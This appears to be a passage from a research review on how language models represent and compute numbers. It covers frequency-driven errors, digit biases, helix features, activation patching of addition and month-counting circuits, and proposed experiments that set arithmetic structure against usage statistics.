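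A task can even produce the same classes in every base. *Transformers know more than they can tell* (Charton and Narayanan, 2025) uses a rule from the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem. Starting from an odd number n, one repeatedly replaces n with (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even, then halves it until the result is odd. For example, 7 becomes 11, then 17, then 26, which is halved to 13. Given 7, the model has to produce 13 in a single step.

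The experiment used 56 models, one for each number base from 2 to 57, and their final accuracy ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in base 24. Yet all of them learned the same classes of numbers in the same order, beginning with those that leave remainder 1 on division by 8. These classes determine how many times to apply each part of the rule. The base-11 model was nearly perfect on numbers that leave remainder 1, 9 or 11 on division by 16 and got almost none of the rest right, even though the last digit of a number in base 11 doesn't show whether it is odd.

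This is the best evidence from training on arithmetic that a model can learn residue classes because the mathematics requires them. The evidence comes from the model's answers, so it doesn't show how the classes appear in the model's vectors. The task also differs from predicting text, which rarely requires knowing a number's remainder when divided by 16.

*The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, 2026) explains why some bases are easier than others. The task was a single Collatz step, which halves even numbers and turns an odd n into 3n + 1. In base 6, a digit 2 becomes 6 when tripled and passes on a carry of 1 whether the incoming carry is 0, 1 or 2. In base 8, a digit 5 becomes 15 and passes on 1 if the incoming carry is 0 but 2 if it is 1 or 2, so a change in the last digit can affect digits much further along.

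The model needed about 400 training numbers to reach 90% accuracy in base 6, but about 6,000 in base 8. When 5n + 1 replaced 3n + 1, the easy bases were multiples of 5. The difficulty therefore depends on the operation and the base together.

Gomezjurado Gonzalez also found that a linear probe could recover remainders that depend on the last few digits just as well from an untrained network as from a trained one, because the digits were already in the input. A probe's success may therefore not show what a model has learned if the model reads numerals digit by digit, as do some of the models other researchers have probed. This is less of a concern for Fu and colleagues' embeddings of single-token numbers, because random vectors contain nothing that would help a probe with numbers left out of the fitting.

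### Other tokenizers, languages and later training

Current language models face different arithmetic tasks because they split numbers into tokens differently. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), early Llama models and the Qwen family split numerals into single digits, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have tokens for numbers of up to three digits. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) notes that a single-digit model has to compute only the next digit of an answer, whereas a model with longer tokens may have to compute the whole answer at once. A single-digit model also has only ten digit embeddings, so any pattern that covers larger numbers has to form in later layers.

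No published study seems to have trained comparable models on languages with different number systems and then compared the geometry of their number vectors. Research on other languages has mostly tested the models' answers. For example, Bhattacharya, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models*, found that models struggle with puzzles about unfamiliar numeral systems unless the puzzles explicitly mark operations such as addition. Such results don't show whether models trained on a language that groups numbers by ten thousands, or counts partly in twenties, would form different circles.

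Similarly, no study appears to have measured number geometry before and after reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers, even though this is the training that most clearly favours an arithmetical reading on theories like Shea's.

The closest results are indirect. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of a model's parameters, in some cases as little as 5%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identifies a set of internal features that training on mathematics strengthens. Switching off these features in the trained model cut its accuracy on school-level word problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, while switching off features related to formatting changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. The number vectors might therefore stay much the same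 while the model uses them differently.

Researchers could check this by probing an open model just before and after reinforcement learning. Remainders after division by 3 and 7 would be more informative than last digits, which probes can already read almost perfectly from the embeddings of ordinary language models.

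## Behavioural evidence from number errors and preferences

Measuring a model's number vectors requires access to its internals, but anyone can check its answers. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, asked GPT-4 to count the letters in a list. It correctly answered 30 for a list of 30 letters, but it also answered 30 for a list of 29. People write 30 much more often than 29, so the mistake looks like an effect of how often each number appears in text.

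Whether this counts against the arithmetic view depends on what GPT-4's internal state has to match to be correct. If the task is to give the true count and the state stands for the number of letters, then 30 is a misrepresentation. If the state stands for how often people write each number, ranking 30 above 29 is accurate. But 30 is probably wrong even as a prediction of text, because someone who has just counted 29 letters usually writes 29. Anyone who interprets the state as tracking usage therefore has to specify whether they mean how common a number is overall or in that context.

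### Why common answers attract mistakes

McCoy and colleagues explain such mistakes with Bayes' rule. For a question q and a possible answer a,

$$P(a \mid q) \propto P(q \mid a)\,P(a).$$

P(a) is how common the answer is in general, and P(q | a) is how well the question fits it. For a perfect counter, the fit is zero for every wrong answer, so P(a) makes no difference. An imperfect counter gives some weight to several answers. Suppose a list fits 29 with weight 0.6 and 30 with weight 0.4, and 30 is four times as common in text. The products are 0.6 × 1 and 0.4 × 4, so 30 gets 73% of the probability. If the weights are 0.99 and 0.01, 30 gets only 4%. Frequency should therefore matter most on problems that a model finds hard. The argument holds whether or not the model calculates the two factors separately.

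### Common numbers in sums and counts

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, found that GPT-J's accuracy varied greatly with how often numbers appear in its training text. GPT-J is one of the models whose number vectors Kantamneni and Tegmark describe as a helix. Its training text is public, so Razeghi and colleagues could count how often each number occurs. They set problems with a first number below 100 and a second from 1 to 50. Using prompts with two worked examples, they compared accuracy on the most common tenth of first numbers with accuracy on the least common tenth.

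| Task | Problems answered correctly | Gap between common and rare first numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 35.9% | 77.6 percentage points |
| Addition | 88.2% | 16.8 percentage points |

A helix may help more with addition than with multiplication, because adding angles doesn't give the angle of a product. But the largest possible gap for addition is also smaller, since GPT-J got most of the sums right.

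Common numbers tend to be small or round, so they can be easier to multiply for reasons unrelated to text, as 10 × 7 is easier than 83 × 7. GPT-J's accuracy was more than 20 points higher when multiplying 24 than when multiplying 23. The two numbers are almost the same size, but 24 has small factors and 23 is prime. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim, and frequency had hardly any effect in one of their tasks, converting decades to years, which only requires appending a zero. With eight examples, GPT-J reached 99.6% accuracy on this task, and the gap between common and rare numbers disappeared.

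McCoy and colleagues controlled for size in their counting test. They chose numbers up to 100 that were at least twice as common as the numbers one or two places away, and compared accuracy on each with accuracy on those four neighbours. The neighbours of 30 are 28, 29, 31 and 32, which average 30. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were much more accurate on the common numbers. This is better evidence, although many of the common numbers are probably round. A model that counted approximately and rounded to the nearest ten would show the same pattern, even if it had learned nothing about how often people write each number.

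Accuracy also depends on how common a calculation is. GPT-4 was 33% accurate when asked to multiply by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but 0% accurate when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. When McCoy and colleagues chose inputs that gave both formulas the same answers, GPT-4 scored 44% on the first and 0% on the second, so the frequency of the answers can't explain the difference.

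### Too many 1s

Shao and colleagues found that small digits are more common than large ones in a training corpus, then tested six open models on seven kinds of problem: addition or subtraction, multiplication, division, evaluating formulas, finding roots, solving equations and continuing sequences. The digits 0 to 9 appear equally often in the correct answers, so an unbiased model should write 1 about 10% of the time. Across the last four tasks, Llama 2, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 wrote it between 11% and 22% of the time. In Mistral's wrong answers, the first wrong digit was skewed even more towards small values, roughly as Benford's law predicts.

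Arithmetic could produce a similar bias. The product of two randomly chosen numbers is more likely to begin with a small digit, so a model that guessed plausible products would write too many 1s whatever its training text contained. But the bias also appeared when the model only had to read a number. Llama 3.1 8B had to identify the last number in a list before doubling it, and it did so more accurately when the digits were 1 or 2 than when they were 8 or 9. In one case, it gave 1.81 as the last number in a list ending "1.81, 8.26".

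To locate the bias, Shao and colleagues converted each layer's vectors into next-token probabilities, a technique called the logit lens. They looked at layers where 1 was no more probable than 3 or 6 and found that 1 gained probability fastest in the layers that followed. Most of the bias came from the feed-forward parts of the late layers, which process each token's vector separately. The neurons in these parts favour digits roughly in proportion to how often they occur in the corpus. The correlation is 0.949, but it involves at most ten digits, and two lists that both decline from small digits to large ones will usually correlate strongly.

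Switching off the 0.01% of neurons that most favoured 1 reduced the share of 1s in all four models. It corrected some answers but spoiled others. In Qwen2.5-7B, it corrected 3.49% of the formula problems, but overall accuracy rose by only 1.22 percentage points, so about 2.3% of answers must have changed from right to wrong. For roots, it corrected 4.96%, but accuracy fell by 0.80 points. The researchers also allowed the models to write only a digit at these steps, which could itself have changed some answers. So the neurons influence which digit a model writes, but the experiment doesn't show that corpus frequencies gave them this influence. Shao and colleagues say that establishing this would require changing the training text.

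### Numerals that look alike

Some of the corrected mistakes were copying slips. A model wrote 14110 for 14100 in one problem and 5241 for 5240 in another. A preference for the digit 1 explains both slips better than a preference for common whole numbers, which should have prevented them because the correct numbers are rounder and so probably more common.

Each wrong numeral differs from the right one by a single character but is also close in value, so these slips don't show whether similarity in characters or in value matters. A third mistake is more informative because the model gave 5,856 ÷ 366 as 161 instead of 16, which adds only one character but makes the answer about ten times too large. This is easier to explain if the model was producing digits one after another than if it was estimating a size. But the three examples were chosen to illustrate successful corrections, so they can't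 show how common such errors are. A fuller test would compare slips like 74100 for 14100, which change one character but greatly change the value, with slips like 20000 for 19999, which change every character but barely change the value.

Similar spelling and frequency can also combine to cause errors. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode sentences in which they had replaced one word with an unlikely one. GPT-4 often wrote a more likely word with nearly the same spelling, such as "own" for "owl". The numerical equivalent would be writing 365 when the answer is 356.

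### Models that reason step by step

Since 2024, developers have trained many models to write out intermediate steps before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested an early example, OpenAI's o1-preview. It did about equally well on the common and rare formulas, where GPT-4's scores had differed sharply. But on one cipher task, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to use more tokens when the right answer was improbable. McCoy and colleagues didn't repeat the counting test, so the results don't show whether o1-preview would still confuse 29 with 30.

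Equal accuracy on two versions of a task may only mean that the test is too easy. The model sorted words equally well in alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order until McCoy and colleagues made all the words begin with the same letter. It then did much better in alphabetical order, which is more common.

Frequency effects also appear in somewhat newer models, although the evidence concerns the wording of questions. *Adam's Law* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3 answered 71.5% of mathematics problems correctly in more common wording and 63.6% in less common wording. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 88.8% and 80.5%. These results don't show whether models still do better with common numbers when the wording stays the same.

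Writing out steps might reduce some frequency effects more than others. If a model adds 123 and 233 one column at a time, it produces 6, 5 and 3 separately, so the frequency of 356 in text matters less. A preference for certain digits could still affect every step.

### Choices without a right answer

Models often favour round numbers when several answers are acceptable. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that 89% to 100% of the percentages models recommended in investment advice were multiples of 5. An even spread over whole percentages would give about 20%. When the GPT-5.4 models had to search the web first, the share fell to between 63% and 69%.

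Language models tuned to follow instructions avoid multiples of ten when asked for a random number. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) calculated the probability that open models with up to 8 billion parameters gave to each possible answer, before and after this tuning. For numbers from 1 to 100, untuned models chose multiples of ten 0.92 times as often as they would if every number were equally likely. For tuned models, the figure was 0.00.

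The untuned models didn't follow overall frequency either. With the exponent Cacioli measured in web text, 1 should be about 35 times as common as 100. But these models gave 1 about 0.36 times the average probability of the numbers between them, and 100 about 0.41 times. Tuned models almost never chose 1 or 100. When choosing from 1 to 10, most chose 7, but from 1 to 100 the most common favourite was 42, in only 13 of 33 cases. Ansari switched off step-by-step reasoning in the models that had it, so the results may not apply to their normal use.

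*Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) reports a similar pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which favoured 47 and 57. Multiples of ten were also the least popular choices in an online survey of 200,000 people. Tuned models may have learned such habits from examples written by people, but Ansari couldn't check this because the developers haven't published their tuning data.

A preference for what people write in each context could explain both the round percentages and the random numbers, since people round percentages but avoid round numbers when they want to seem random. A fixed preference for common numbers can't explain both. The model isn't making an arithmetical mistake in either task, since someone who can add perfectly may still choose 37 as a random number. These preferences therefore show that usage affects answers, but they don't show that the number vectors lack arithmetic structure.

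The same preferences could affect the scores a model gives, where some answers are better than others. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) uses random numbers generated by a model to estimate which scores the model favours, then uses the estimate to correct the model's ratings of other models' work.

### A frequency-matched test

To test whether such preferences affect arithmetic, researchers could compare equally difficult sums whose answers differ in frequency:

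- 123 + 242 = **365** and 123 + 233 = **356**
- 412 + 335 = **747** and 412 + 362 = **774**

Neither sum in a pair requires carrying, and the two answers contain the same digits. None of the answers is a multiple of ten, so rounding to tens doesn't favour either. But 365 is the number of days in a year and 747 is a famous aircraft, so both are probably more common in text than their partners. Researchers would need to confirm this in the model's training text and use hundreds of pairs in which the numbers being added are also equally common.

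The numbers should also be the same length in tokens. According to *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026), Singh and Strouse found in 2024 that a leading model's accuracy and characteristic errors depended on how the tokenizer split numbers.

| Candidate target | Accuracy on the two sums | Likely mistakes on 123 + 233 |
|---|---|---|
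| Arithmetic structure | Equal | 355 or 357, which are close in size |
| Numeral system | Equal | 346 or 456, with one digit wrong |
| Usage statistics | Higher for 365 if overall frequency matters | 365 or another common number |
| Described quantities | Equal for bare sums, but higher for 365 in questions about days | 365 in questions about a year |

Some mistakes would remain ambiguous. An answer that is off by exactly ten could come from a wrong tens digit, or from a helix whose period-10 circle is accurate but whose linear component is imprecise.

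Clearly higher accuracy on sums that equal 365 would show that how often a complete number appears in text affects addition. Equal accuracy wouldn't rule out an influence from the statistics of text, because digit patterns learned from written sums would work equally well for common and rare answers.

With 1,000 sums in each group, a difference between 96% and 90% accuracy would be very unlikely to arise by chance, since its standard error is about 1.1 percentage points. If a model gets nearly every sum right, researchers could use longer sums or compare the probabilities it gives to the correct answers. They should also repeat the test with and without written steps.

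### The same answer from different states

Even a clear frequency effect might begin after the model has computed the sum. Its middle layers could represent 356 accurately while later layers add probability to 365. The late-layer digit bias is consistent with this. But frequency can also affect earlier processing. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found that models represent relations such as "lead singer of" linearly once the names involved are common enough in the training text. If something similar happens with numbers, rare ones might have less regular vectors from the start.

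Correct answers can be equally hard to interpret. A model may have memorised common sums, but high accuracy on a large set of rare ones is evidence of a general procedure. Accuracy does not show which procedure the model uses, because it could get the same answers by following rules for columns of digits, adding angles on a helix, or running a calculator program.

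## Interventions on the structure a model uses

A linear probe can find a helix in a model's number vectors even if the model never uses the helix to add. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change a vector while the model processes a question and see how the answer changes. This shows which parts of the geometry the model's answer depends on. Such evidence is needed to apply theories on which a structure represents numbers only if the model exploits the correspondence between the two.

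The basic technique is activation patching. Suppose a researcher runs a model on "47 + 36 =" and saves the vector for 47 at some layer. The researcher then runs it on "12 + 36 =" and replaces the vector for 12 with the saved one. If the answer changes from 48 to 83, the saved vector contains the information about the first number that the model needs to produce the answer.

### Replacing a number with its helix

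In 2024, Zhou and colleagues found that Fourier features were critical for addition in a version of GPT-2 with extra training on arithmetic. They had only preliminary evidence for larger models without such training. Kantamneni and Tegmark then studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which had learned to add from general text.

They patched in their formula's closest approximation of a saved vector, rather than the vector itself. The formula uses a line and four circles to describe each number with nine coordinates, whereas GPT-J's vectors have 4,096. They measured how much each patch raised the correct answer's logit, the raw score that a model converts into a probability. The table gives the average rise in GPT-J at the layer where each patch worked best.

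| Task for a number a | Whole vector | Line and circles | Circles only | First nine principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add another number | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 |
| Subtract 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 |
| Divide by 5, ignoring the remainder | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 |
| Multiply by 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 |
| Give the remainder on division by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 |

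The helix had about 86% of the whole vector's effect on addition. The line contributed little, probably because the numbers were all below 100 and a circle of period 100 already distinguishes them by size. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. Removing the helix's directions from the vectors harmed addition about as much as removing the vectors entirely.

The helix did less well on division, multiplication and solving equations, where the first nine principal components had a larger effect than the helix. GPT-J's number vectors therefore seem to contain other structure that the model uses for these tasks.

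Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced how GPT-J adds. Attention heads, which copy information between tokens, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The feed-forward parts of layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" does not show exactly how GPT-J combines the helices for the two numbers. Adding angles requires multiplication, since cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, and the paper could not isolate this calculation. The helix for the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other models. The evidence that GPT-J stores numbers and sums on helices is therefore stronger than the evidence that it adds by rotating them.

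### Rules for groups of numbers

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) gives a different account of the same kind of calculation. The researchers studied neurons, each of which computes a single number in the feed-forward part of a layer. In Llama-3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer in the second half of the model were enough to explain most of its success at arithmetic.

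Many of these neurons follow simple rules. For example, one responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. It helps with 226 − 68 = 158 but doesn't distinguish 158 from 159. Other neurons respond to other properties, such as whether the first number is even. The model produces the correct answer because many rules raise its logit at once. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", which they distinguish both from a general algorithm and from memorising every answer.

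The classification covered 91% of the most important neurons. Switching off all the neurons that followed one rule lowered accuracy on problems to which the rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. The problems the model got wrong without any neurons switched off had slightly more relevant neurons on average than those it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support. The mistakes therefore didn't come from a shortage of rules.

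This challenges the claim that the model has learned addition as a single operation. Nikankin and colleagues regard Fourier features as only part of the mechanism. But the two accounts may describe the same process at different scales, because a neuron that responds to a last digit can get that information from a circle of period 10, and one that responds to a range of values can get it from the line or a longer wave.

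For structural theories, it matters how a neuron responds to numbers around the circle. If its response rose and fell smoothly, the order of the last digits would matter, but if it responded only to numbers ending in 7, the order of the other last digits would make no difference. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs to GPT-J's important neurons as smooth waves, and these gave about 75% of the performance of the real inputs. This suggests that the order matters in GPT-J, although about a quarter of the performance remains unexplained.

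### How Llama counts months

Feucht and colleagues asked whether Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" by moving around its circle of months, or by adding 6 to 8 and converting 14 to February.

The model's mistakes suggest that it doesn't simply move round the circle. With January as 1, it answered every question correctly when the sum was 12 or less. Accuracy fell to 68.1% for sums from 13 to 24, and to 30.8% for sums from 25 to 36. On a circle, going from November to March should be no harder than going from January to May.

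To locate the calculation, Feucht and colleagues used interchange interventions, which patch only part of a vector. For example, one question might be "What month is six months after October?" and another "What month is two months after April?". If we move only the starting month from the first question to the second, the model should answer "December" (two months after October). If we move only the number of months, it should answer "October" (six months after April).

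A search method called distributed alignment search finds the directions in the vector that hold each piece of information. Let R be a matrix whose columns are these directions, h₁ the vector from the question we are changing, and h₂ the vector from the other question. The patched vector is

$$h = h_1 + R\,(R^{T}h_2 - R^{T}h_1).$$

The formula replaces the coordinates along the chosen directions and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. The intervention on months of the year used eight directions out of 4,096.

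Just before the feed-forward part of layer 18, swapping the starting month worked in 93.4% of test cases and swapping the number of months worked in 97.5%. Just after it, swapping the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often, but the researchers could now swap the answer, with 85.2% success. The model therefore seems to combine the starting month and the number of months in this part of layer 18. Weekdays, hours and ordinary sums showed a similar change at the same place.

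The months circle was present in every layer at the token for the starting month. But the model does the calculation at the last token of the question, where no reliable circle appeared until layers 22 to 25. By then, it had already combined the month and the number.

### Patching in both directions

If Llama counts months by ordinary addition, its vector for "six months after August" should contain the same sum as its vector for "6 + 8 =". Feucht and colleagues tested this by moving the sum between the two kinds of question.

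Patching the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months was expected to make the model answer "February", whatever the original question. With the patch at layer 18, the model gave the expected month about as often as it answered ordinary month questions correctly. Across months, weekdays and hours, such patches succeeded at least 40% of the time.

They also patched in the other direction. Moving the sum from "six months after August" into an addition problem should make the model answer 14, although the question about months contains no numerals. These patches produced the expected number in over 60% of cases and never produced a month. This success rate includes answers that were too large by exactly 100, such as 114. Sums of months are always small, so the model may not need to record their hundreds digit.

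The clearest evidence against rotation comes from month problems with different sums but the same answer. One month after August and nine months after December are both September, but the sums are 9 and 21. On a circle of twelve, 9 and 21 would be the same point. When activations from the two problems were patched into an addition problem, the model gave different numbers, so it must still have distinguished the two sums at layer 18.

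When the model answered a month question wrongly, patching could still recover the correct sum, and did so 63% of the time. For example, the month twenty months after October is June, and the sum is 30 (10 + 20). The model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month.

These results are more convincing than the search for directions alone, because Feucht and colleagues found the directions separately for each task, without training them to exchange sums between tasks. A search for directions with a certain effect might find some that the model doesn't normally use that way.

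### Steering with base-ten circles

Feucht and colleagues next asked how the model stores these sums. They trained probes on ordinary addition to find circles of periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, then used the circles to change the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours, a technique called steering.

Suppose the question is "What month is four months after March?". The sum is 7, and the answer is July. To steer the model towards June, we change the sum to 6 by moving the vector from 252° to 216° on the circle of period 10, from 144° to 72° on the circle of period 5, and so on. If r is the vector's original distance from the centre of a circle of period T, its new position for a target sum n is

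$$10\,r\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right).$$

On average, steering made the intended answers much more probable in all the tasks. Because the probes were trained only on addition, their effect on the month tasks is good evidence that the model uses the same base-ten features for both.

But the factor of 10 in the formula is a serious limitation because it places the vector ten times as far from the centre as it was originally, which probably produces states that never occur in normal use. Results also varied by question, with steering working for most targets with "seven months after January" but largely failing with "three months after January". Feucht and colleagues conclude that these features may not fully control the later layers.

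### Twenty-eight shared neurons

The researchers also found that 28 neurons in the feed-forward part of layer 18, about 0.2% of that part's neurons, contribute strongly to the directions holding the sum. The next table shows the model's accuracy with these neurons switched off, and with all the others in that part switched off instead.

| Task | Normal accuracy | 28 neurons off | All others off | Guessing |
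|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, numbers up to 100 | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |
| Months, up to 12 ahead | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays, up to 7 ahead | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| Hours, up to 24 ahead | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |

The neurons form groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. One neuron in the period-10 group responds to seven hours after 06:00, seven months after June, and seventeen hours after 16:00. The sums are 13, 13 and 33, which all end in 3. Two other neurons distinguish odd sums from even ones. Switching off these two shifts some probability from the correct answer to neighbouring answers.

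Within each group, the neurons' contributions add like arrows of different lengths, and their total points to the sum's position on the circle. This explains part of the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate in GPT-J. Each neuron in Llama's feed-forward layers multiplies two quantities. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one quantity depends mainly on the starting month, day or hour, and the other depends mainly on the number to add. Adding angles requires this kind of multiplication.

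The neurons are also compatible with the bag-of-heuristics explanation, since each one captures only part of the sum. But the neurons in each group work together to add on one circle, so they aren't an arbitrary collection of rules.

All these results concern a single model and questions that count forwards. Nobody has shown that the model uses the same neurons to answer "What month is four months before July?", or how it turns 14 into February. The model's normal accuracy also fell to 18.8% when the question was reworded to ask in which month a pregnant woman would give birth.

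The case for ordinary addition is weaker for weekdays than for months and hours, because patching and steering imply different numberings of the days. If Monday is 1, patching from weekdays into addition gives numbers that are 4 too large, as if Monday were 5. Steering works best if Saturday is 0, which would make Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues don't claim to understand how the model numbers the days.

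### Clear geometry with little effect

Cacioli tested the logarithmic number line on a different task, deciding which of two quantities is larger. The planned test used numerals, but the models got at least 97.6% of the answers right, which left little room to observe an effect. Cacioli then tried harder comparisons, such as "three dozen" against "twenty-eight". Cacioli designed this second test after seeing the first result, so it was exploratory.

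Cacioli pushed the models' vectors along the direction that best predicted the logarithm of a number, then compared the resulting change in the probability of an answer with the change from pushing in random directions.

| Model and layer | Change in probability | Size compared with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 5 | 0.028 | 4.07 times |
| Llama, layer 23 | 0.001 or 0.011 | 1.22 times |
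| Mistral, layer 13 | 0.011 | 2.85 times |
| Mistral, layer 22 | 0.001 | 2.29 times |

The logarithmic geometry was clearest at layer 23 in Llama and layer 22 in Mistral, yet pushing along the line had little effect there. The preprint gives two figures for the effect at Llama's layer 23, both smaller than the effect at layer 5. In Mistral, the contrast between layers was much weaker relative to random directions.

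These results don't rule out that the models use the later number line. Cacioli fitted the direction to only 26 numbers in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so many other directions would have fitted equally well. The models might also use the line in a way that a push in one direction can't reveal, or might have finished the comparison before layer 23. Cacioli suggests that the later geometry could help predict text about quantities instead. In that case, researchers who choose the layer with the clearest number line could be studying a line that the models don't use to compare numbers.

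### What the shared sum represents

The way people use month names can produce the months circle, but it doesn't explain how Llama counts months. We wouldn't expect a model that used only the cycle of month names to distinguish 9 from 21, or to produce 14 when researchers patch a month question into a sum. The same neurons also help with hours and ordinary addition, which don't involve month names. For this task, the shared sum is better evidence of arithmetic structure than of calendar usage.

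The months circle may still represent something. It might help the model convert 14 to February in later layers, or answer questions about the weather in February. Feucht and colleagues didn't test these uses.

The sum seems to represent a number rather than a numeral, even though the model encodes it with base-ten periods. Neither the question "What month is six months after August?" nor its answer contains a numeral, and February is correct because it comes six months after August, whatever the last digit of 14 is. Base ten therefore seems to be part of how the model encodes the sum, as it is in a calculator with decimal wheels, and not part of what the sum represents.

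The argument is weaker for ordinary sums. The correct answer to "6 + 8 =" is the numeral 14, so the model's success depends on both addition and notation. A model trained on text in another base would be a useful comparison. If base ten is only part of how the model calculates, the new model should count months equally well using circles with different periods.

None of these interventions compares arithmetic with usage directly, so a supporter of the usage view could still say that Llama adds only because this helps it predict what people write. Kantamneni and Tegmark compared the helix with other mathematical curves, but not with an arrangement based on word counts. Feucht and colleagues tested whether patches produced the expected sum or month. They did not test whether the patches improved the prediction of ordinary text.

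### Making arithmetic and usage compete

Williams proposes an experiment to compare two rival structures. Researchers would adjust a model's vectors to match one structure more closely, then adjust them to match the other, and see which change improves the model's performance more. Williams describes the experiment for countries and capitals. The two structures call for different adjustments in cases like Australia and Sydney, where the city mentioned most often may not be the capital.

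Performance has to mean success at the task the model was trained to do, so Williams would measure next-token probability in a model trained only on text, and whether the answers are true in a model that was later rewarded for true answers.

Williams discusses an experiment by Chen and colleagues that comes close. They moved language models' vectors for cities towards or away from positions that matched the cities' real locations. Moving the vectors away made the models much worse at naming the right country, while moving them closer helped only slightly. But Chen and colleagues didn't move the vectors towards a pattern based on text. They also measured whether the models' answers were true, although the models were trained only to predict text.

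We can adapt the proposal to numbers, as in this hypothetical experiment on the vector for 50. We could move it towards the midpoint between the vectors for 49 and 51 to make it better match the order of the integers, or towards the midpoint between the vectors for 25 and 100 to make it better match usage. The second move assumes that people often mention 25 and 100 with 50, which we would first need to confirm in the model's training text.

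The two moves have to be equally large. If v is the original vector, m is the chosen midpoint and δ is the distance to move, the new vector is

$$v' = v + \delta\,\frac{m - v}{\lVert m - v\rVert}.$$

We would then separately measure the model's accuracy on exact sums such as 50 + 23 and the probability it gives to the actual next token in ordinary passages that mention 50, leaving out written sums. Moving the vector the same distance in random directions would show how much damage any change of that size causes.

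The midpoint between 49 and 51 poses a difficulty because both numbers are odd, so on a circle of period 2 their midpoint is opposite 50. The table shows where both midpoints would lie if the vectors formed a perfect helix whose circles all had radius 1.

| Part of the helix | 50 | Midpoint of 49 and 51 | Midpoint of 25 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 50 | 50 | 62.5 |
| Circle of period 2 | 0° | 180° | At the centre |
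| Circle of period 5 | 0° | 0°, at a radius of 0.31 | 0° |
| Circle of period 10 | 0° | 0°, at a radius of 0.81 | At the centre |
| Circle of period 100 | 180° | 180°, at a radius of almost 1 | 45°, at a radius of 0.71 |

Moving 50 towards the first midpoint would keep its size right but weaken the information that it is even. The model might then answer 72 or 74 to 50 + 23, because it relies on the circle of period 2 to separate neighbouring answers. We could wrongly conclude that arithmetic structure doesn't matter, when the move had damaged part of that structure.

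A better arithmetical target would be the position predicted for 50 by fitting the line and circles to all the other numbers. A better usage target would be based on counts of all the words and numbers that occur near 50 in the model's training text. The experiment should also cover many other numbers and several layers.

| Result, compared with random moves | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The arithmetical move helps more with both sums and ordinary text | Arithmetic structure explains success by either standard |
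| The usage move helps more with both | Usage statistics explain success, even in exact sums |
| The arithmetical move helps more with sums, and the usage move with ordinary text | The model uses the same vector in different ways, which may give it different contents |
| Neither move has a distinct effect | The model doesn't rely on either match at that layer, or other information makes up for the change |
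| Both moves do more harm than random ones | The model depends on the position of 50, but neither target describes the position it needs |

If the vectors are already close to the best position, moving them toward either target may not help much, as with the cities in Chen and colleagues' experiment, so researchers should also move them away from each target. If the model relies on arithmetic structure for sums, weakening the vectors' match with that structure should harm its sums more than weakening their match with usage by the same amount.

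The third result in the table would be the hardest to interpret. By Williams's standard, prediction would count for more if the model was trained only on text, but the text it has to predict also includes sums. The sums would count for more if the model was later rewarded for correct answers.

Even if the arithmetical target did better, the numeral system could still explain the result, because a fitted helix normally includes base-ten circles. To separate the two explanations, researchers could repeat the test with questions that contain no numerals, such as questions about months, and move the sum at layer 18 instead of the vector for 50.
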